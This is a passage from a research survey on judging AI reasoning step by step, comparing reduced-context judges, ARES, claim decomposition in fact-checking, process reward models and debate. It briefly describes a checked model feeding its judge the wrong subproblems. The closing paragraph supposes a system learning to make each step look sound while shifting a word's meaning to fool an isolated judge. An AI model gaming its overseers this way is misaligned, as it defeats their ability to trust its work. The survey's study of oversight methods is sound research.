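| GPT-4o, premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

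The judges found more of the original errors with less context, by 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o. But the largest gains are in the last column, where the program assigns the label. These gains are useful to someone who wants to know which lines of a solution to repair, but they matter much less for a verdict on the whole argument. Under the weakest-link rule, the solution above fails at step 1, whatever label step 3 gets.

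A verdict on the whole argument depends more on how often the judge rejects sound steps, and the reduced context made such mistakes more common. In solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset that reached the correct final answer, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 96 per cent of steps correctly when it saw all the earlier steps, but only 78 per cent when it saw just the premises. If the mistakes were independent, a sound five-step solution would pass 83 per cent of the time with full context and 29 per cent with premises only. Mistakes probably cluster in the harder solutions, which would narrow the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 99 to 92 per cent, and did not fall on GSM8K.

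Part of the improvement may also come from the reduced-context judge having an easier task. It answered two simpler questions and left the last label to the program, while the full-context judge had to choose among four labels at once. The experiment doesn't show how a judge with full context would do on the simpler questions. The reference labels came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. When two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand, they disagreed with the error labels in five.

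### Who chooses the premises

In Mukherjee and colleagues' method, a model reads all the earlier steps to find the premises of each new one, so that the judge doesn't have to. The larger models found most of the premises. Llama 3.1 70B found over 96 per cent on every dataset, and using o1-preview's list of premises instead made little difference to the results. A missing premise may lead the judge to reject a sound step, but an extra one does no great harm.

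In Ought's experiment, the expert who built the claim tree chose the premises and might have been arguing for a false claim. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes what can go wrong when the system under review chooses what the judge checks. In one case, a judge answered all 42 of its test cases correctly, but the model it was supposed to check had given it the wrong subproblems. In another kind of failure, the judge never saw the final answer, so a correct verdict on the parts did not test how the model had combined them.

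The same paper finds this gap even with Lean, a very strict proof checker. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement. But if a language model wrote the statement and the list of cases to cover, Lean cannot confirm that the statement means what the original argument meant, or that the list is complete. Someone has to check both against the original argument.

### Using only the steps that have passed

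ARES, a method proposed by You et al., is a middle course between showing the judge everything and showing it only the direct premises. The judge can use the facts of the problem and any earlier steps that passed. In the equation example, steps 1 and 2 fail, so the judge can't use them to check step 3. Nothing that remains implies *x* = 5, so step 3 fails too. This doesn't require a program to trace the premises.

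Judges are often unsure, so ARES works with probabilities. Suppose the judge gives step 1 an 80 per cent chance of following from the problem. ARES keeps step 1 in 80 per cent of its runs and drops it in the rest. If the judge gives step 2 a probability of 0.9 with step 1 included and 0.1 without it, step 2 gets an average score of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. ARES scores each later step in the same way and counts steps that score below a threshold as errors.

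For a chain of ten steps, 265 runs are enough to estimate every score to within 0.1 with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This is the statistical guarantee in the paper's title, and it covers only the error from using a limited number of runs. If the judge is confidently wrong about a step, more runs will give a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

The table gives macro-F1 scores with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the last two datasets, You et al. removed a rule or a recipe instruction so that a later step would have no basis and the steps after it would inherit the error.

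| Dataset | Whole chain at once | Each step with all earlier steps | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (maths) | 0.643 | 0.596 | 0.640 |
| DeltaBench (long model reasoning) | 0.381 | 0.699 | 0.708 |
| ClaimTrees (artificial logic) | 0.628 | 0.491 | 0.903 |
| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking) | 0.530 | 0.428 | 0.633 |

On artificial logic, ARES scored at least 0.89 on chains of up to 50 steps, where the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. Its results on more natural reasoning are much weaker. The paper says that ARES did best on both PRMBench and DeltaBench with this judge, but its own figures show that judging the whole chain at once did equally well on PRMBench. With a smaller judge, Qwen3-4B, judging the whole chain at once scored 0.675 on PRMBench and ARES scored 0.636. On DeltaBench, judging the whole chain at once did poorly, but judging each step with all the earlier ones in view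 did about as well as ARES.

The DeltaBench results therefore support judging one step at a time, but give little reason to hide the earlier steps. You et al. explain that natural datasets contain few inherited errors and that annotators don't always mark them.

They also used the scores to choose between a correct solution and an altered copy containing a mistake, which is closer to judging a whole argument. The better method depended on the scores they used. When they averaged the scores over all steps, the method that shows every earlier step picked the correct solution 79 per cent of the time and ARES 73 per cent. When they used only the final step's score, ARES picked it 66 per cent of the time and the other method 24 per cent. A final step can follow from a false one, so a judge who trusts the earlier steps learns little from the final step about whether the solution is correct.

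### Text split into single claims

Fact-checking systems split text into subclaims because a paragraph can contain both true and false statements, and a single search may not find evidence about all of them. They look for evidence on each subclaim, judge each one separately and combine the verdicts.

*CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example in which checking assertions separately helps. The evidence supports two of a medical claim's three assertions but contradicts the third, about the direction in which certain nerve cells degenerate. A model that reads the whole claim may accept it because most of the evidence is favourable, while a judge who sees only the third assertion finds the contradiction. The paper describes its aggregation rule in two incompatible ways, as a majority vote and as a rule that rejects the claim if any part is refuted. The example works only with the second rule, because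 a majority vote would accept the claim by two to one.

The wider evidence is mixed. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, compared three ways of splitting text against leaving it whole. FactScore is designed to produce the smallest possible facts, Wice also splits text into small facts, and VeriScore keeps only statements that someone could verify. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing would score 50.

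| Text | Judge | Unsplit | VeriScore | Wice | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Single Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Splitting gave the weak judge in the first row a little help and cost the stronger one in the second row up to nine points. Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple formula. Let *A* be the judge's accuracy, which falls as the text becomes more complex. Splitting pays if

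*A*(parts) × (1 − *E*) > *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*),

where *e* is the chance that a search for evidence on the whole text misleads the judge, and *E* is the chance of an error from splitting the text and searching for evidence on all the parts. Suppose *e* is 5 per cent and *E* is 15. A weak judge whose accuracy rises from 60 per cent on the whole to 80 on the parts goes from 57 to 68 per cent overall. A strong judge who improves only from 90 to 93 drops from about 86 to 79.

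Hu and colleagues did not measure *E* and *e*, so the formula organises the results but doesn't predict them. A separate experiment supports the idea, though. They built texts of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat's answers and had a model split each text into a fixed number of subclaims. For single sentences, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine subclaims. For texts of nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six subclaims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

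This seems to contradict Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that larger models gained more from reduced context than smaller ones. But the strong judges in the two tasks differed in how well they already performed. In the maths experiment, even GPT-4o missed about half of the original errors when it saw every earlier step, so it had much room to improve, while the small models often rejected sound steps once they had less context. MiniCheck could already handle a short Wikipedia claim, so splitting the claim mainly added new chances for error.

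### Errors that come from the splitting

Hu and colleagues examined texts that the judge had judged correctly as a whole but incorrectly when they were split into subclaims. They found that the splitting had left out details or logical connections, made wording vague, repeated or over-explained simple facts, or changed the meaning. One text about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, says that the aircraft's success will depend on factors such as its performance in combat. FactScore produced the subclaim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which names neither the aircraft nor what the factor affects. VeriScore left out the sentence about the factors.

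After a model looked for these errors and redid the split, FactScore's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above the 65.3 for unsplit text. Much of the lost accuracy in that case therefore came from poor subclaims rather than from judging parts separately. But better splitting requires a reader who can compare the parts with the original, which the judges of the steps in factored evaluation can't do.

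Several other experiments found that checking parts separately helped little or made results worse. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the judge of that name, split claims into two to four parts and accepted a claim only if the document supported every part. This cost two to four times as much, but GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed and the results for specialised models were mixed. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) split claims about numbers into yes-or-no questions and got worse verdicts, mainly because some questions concerned points that were not central to the claim.

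The evidence has to be split as well as the claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested this on PHEMEPlus, a set of claims for fact-checking. When each subclaim came with its own evidence, F1 rose by about 0.06. When every subclaim came with the same evidence about the original claim, splitting the claim made almost no difference on PHEMEPlus and lowered F1 by about 0.07 on another dataset. This resembles the mathematical result in one respect, since a short claim gives the judge little advantage when it comes with a lot of loosely relevant material.

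### Adding back just enough context

A judge can also mistake what a clearly worded subclaim refers to. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) give the example of a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that includes the claim that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A judge who sees only the name and the medal may accept the claim because of a document about another Ann Jansson. People judging isolated steps had the same trouble with quotes from film reviews. The usual remedy in fact-checking is to rewrite each claim so that it stands alone.

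Gunjal and Durrett tested such rewriting on 726 claims from model-written biographies of people who share their names with others. For each claim, the judge had the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that person's name. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's page.

| Version of the claim | Average length | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on unsupported claims |
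|---|---|---|---|
| Original subclaim | 7.6 words | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Rewritten with a general instruction to add context | 15.6 words | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Rewritten to add only what identifies the person | 15.0 words | 74.7% | 38.8% |

Restoring context clearly helped, but even the best version caught fewer than two in five unsupported claims.

Too much context causes a different problem, because the judge has to verify every added detail. Suppose the subclaim is that an album came out in 2018, and the rewritten version calls it the compilation album *Blackpink in Your Area*. If the evidence confirms the year but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation, the judge may reject a correct date. In a controlled test on claims from ChatGPT's answers, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that between 1.7 and 9.6 per cent of rewritten claims had this fault, depending on the instructions. A biography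 can contain dozens of claims, so several could be affected.

They therefore want each claim to include only as much detail as it needs to have one clear meaning. This is fairly easy for names, since adding a profession or a birthplace is usually enough. Their method assumes that only one name in each claim is ambiguous. It would not catch a term like "the treated group", which has two readings that look equally complete. Ling and colleagues' method missed this sort of ambiguity in a problem about a girl who has 10 quarters and 17 pennies. The model converted the quarters into pennies and counted 267 pennies in total. The judge accepted this step, which is correct if "pennies" means an amount of money but wrong if it means coins.

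Mathematical proofs also depend on unwritten context. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an AI agent accepts a proof only after it has verified every step. It failed to verify three valid proofs. One relied on an assumption of linearity that specialists in the field take for granted, but the agent lacked this background and did not add the assumption. The agent also had trouble with flawed proofs that presented false but unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous style.

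*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) reports the same risk for automatic checks of single equations. For example, a check without context will reject √(*x*²) = *x* even if *x* is defined as positive in the problem. The paper adds that local checks can't establish whether a solution addresses the intended problem or starts from valid premises. It suggests training future models to state their assumptions next to each claim, which would give the judge the missing context.

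### Decomposition in use

Two projects used decomposition on tasks that are hard to supervise as a whole. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), the system summarises passages of a novel, then groups of those summaries, and continues until one summary covers the whole book. The paper describes this as a form of amplification, but the procedure for dividing the task is fixed in advance, so neither a person nor a model has to find good subquestions.

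Training starts with the passages at the bottom of the tree. Once the model can summarise those, people read its summaries to give feedback on the next level. This saves a great deal of reading but limits what they can check. By comparing a chapter summary with the passage summaries below it, a person can see whether it reflects them fairly, but not whether one of them left out the clue that explains the ending. The clue may look unimportant in its own passage, so the person who judged that passage's summary had no particular reason to insist on including it.

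Ought returned to decomposition in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), this time with language models answering questions about scientific papers. A developer starts with a very simple division of the task, compares the results with known answers, and uses a tool called ICE to see what the model did at each stage. If one part keeps failing, the developer divides it further or otherwise changes it, then tests again.

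Here "supervision" means that the developer checks the output or behaviour of individual steps. Unlike the isolated judges in Ought's earlier experiments, the developer can see the whole run and has the right answers for comparison. Ought says that its decompositions improved performance mostly by helping the model use long texts better. This benefit is a good reason to split a task, but it doesn't show that isolated judges can find a flaw when nobody knows the right answer.

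### Why step-level reward models are different

Reward models that score each step of a solution are often called process reward models. Developers train them on step labels and then use their scores to train another model or to choose among its solutions. Like factored evaluation, this method gives a verdict on each step, but the judge of a step usually reads everything that came before it. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) explicitly assumes that a verifier can check each step given the problem and the preceding steps. During training, the verifier has to decide whether a solution is correct and, if it isn't, find the first faulty step.

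*SAFE* (2026) builds its training data the same way, pairing each step with the reasoning before it. In a comparison condition of *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), the judge gets the entire solution and returns a list of verdicts. It is told to mark any step based on an earlier error as incorrect, so it would have to reject *x* = 5 in the equation example.

Suppose a judge has reached step 20 of a 30-step solution. The methods differ in what that judge can see:

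| Method | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Checking the whole solution at once | The problem and all 30 steps |
| Typical step-level reward model | The problem and steps 1 to 20 |
| ARES | The problem, step 20, and whichever earlier steps passed |
| Factored evaluation | Step 20 and its direct premises |

Only the last method keeps the judge's reading short no matter how long the argument gets. With a step-level reward model, a judge checking step 500 has to read the 499 steps before it, which defeats the purpose of checking steps separately if no judge can follow an argument that long. Reading the earlier steps does let the judge notice that a word has changed its meaning or that two numbers conflict. Good results with these models therefore show that verdicts on individual steps are useful, but they don't show that a judge can reach those verdicts without the rest of the argument.

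### No direct comparison with debate

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have given judges the same arguments both as isolated steps and as a debate. Experiments on reduced context have no opponent who objects to a step, and experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, the answer alone or a single judge.

*VeRA* (2026) is a recent example of the last kind. One GPT-5.2 judge and a debate system each classified 195 candidate answers to 58 problems, in three runs. On average, the single judge accepted 24.7 wrong answers per run and debate accepted 3.0. Debate also rejected fewer correct answers, 21.0 compared with 27.7. But the debate system used up to 25 model calls per answer, while the single judge used one. The paper attributes the gain to the exchange and the larger budget together. Twenty-five calls would also be enough to check a 25-step solution one step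 at a time, but nobody knows how well that would have worked on the same answers.

Comparing figures across studies can't fill this gap, because Mukherjee and colleagues count correctly labelled steps, VeRA counts correctly classified answers, and the studies use different judges and problems. In Mukherjee and colleagues' solutions, a small model made some mistakes while trying to solve the problems, and GPT-4o inserted others on instruction. Neither model had learned what an isolated judge overlooks. A system whose reward depended on such a judge could learn to make every step look sound while changing the meaning of a word between steps, as people did in the debates about icebergs.
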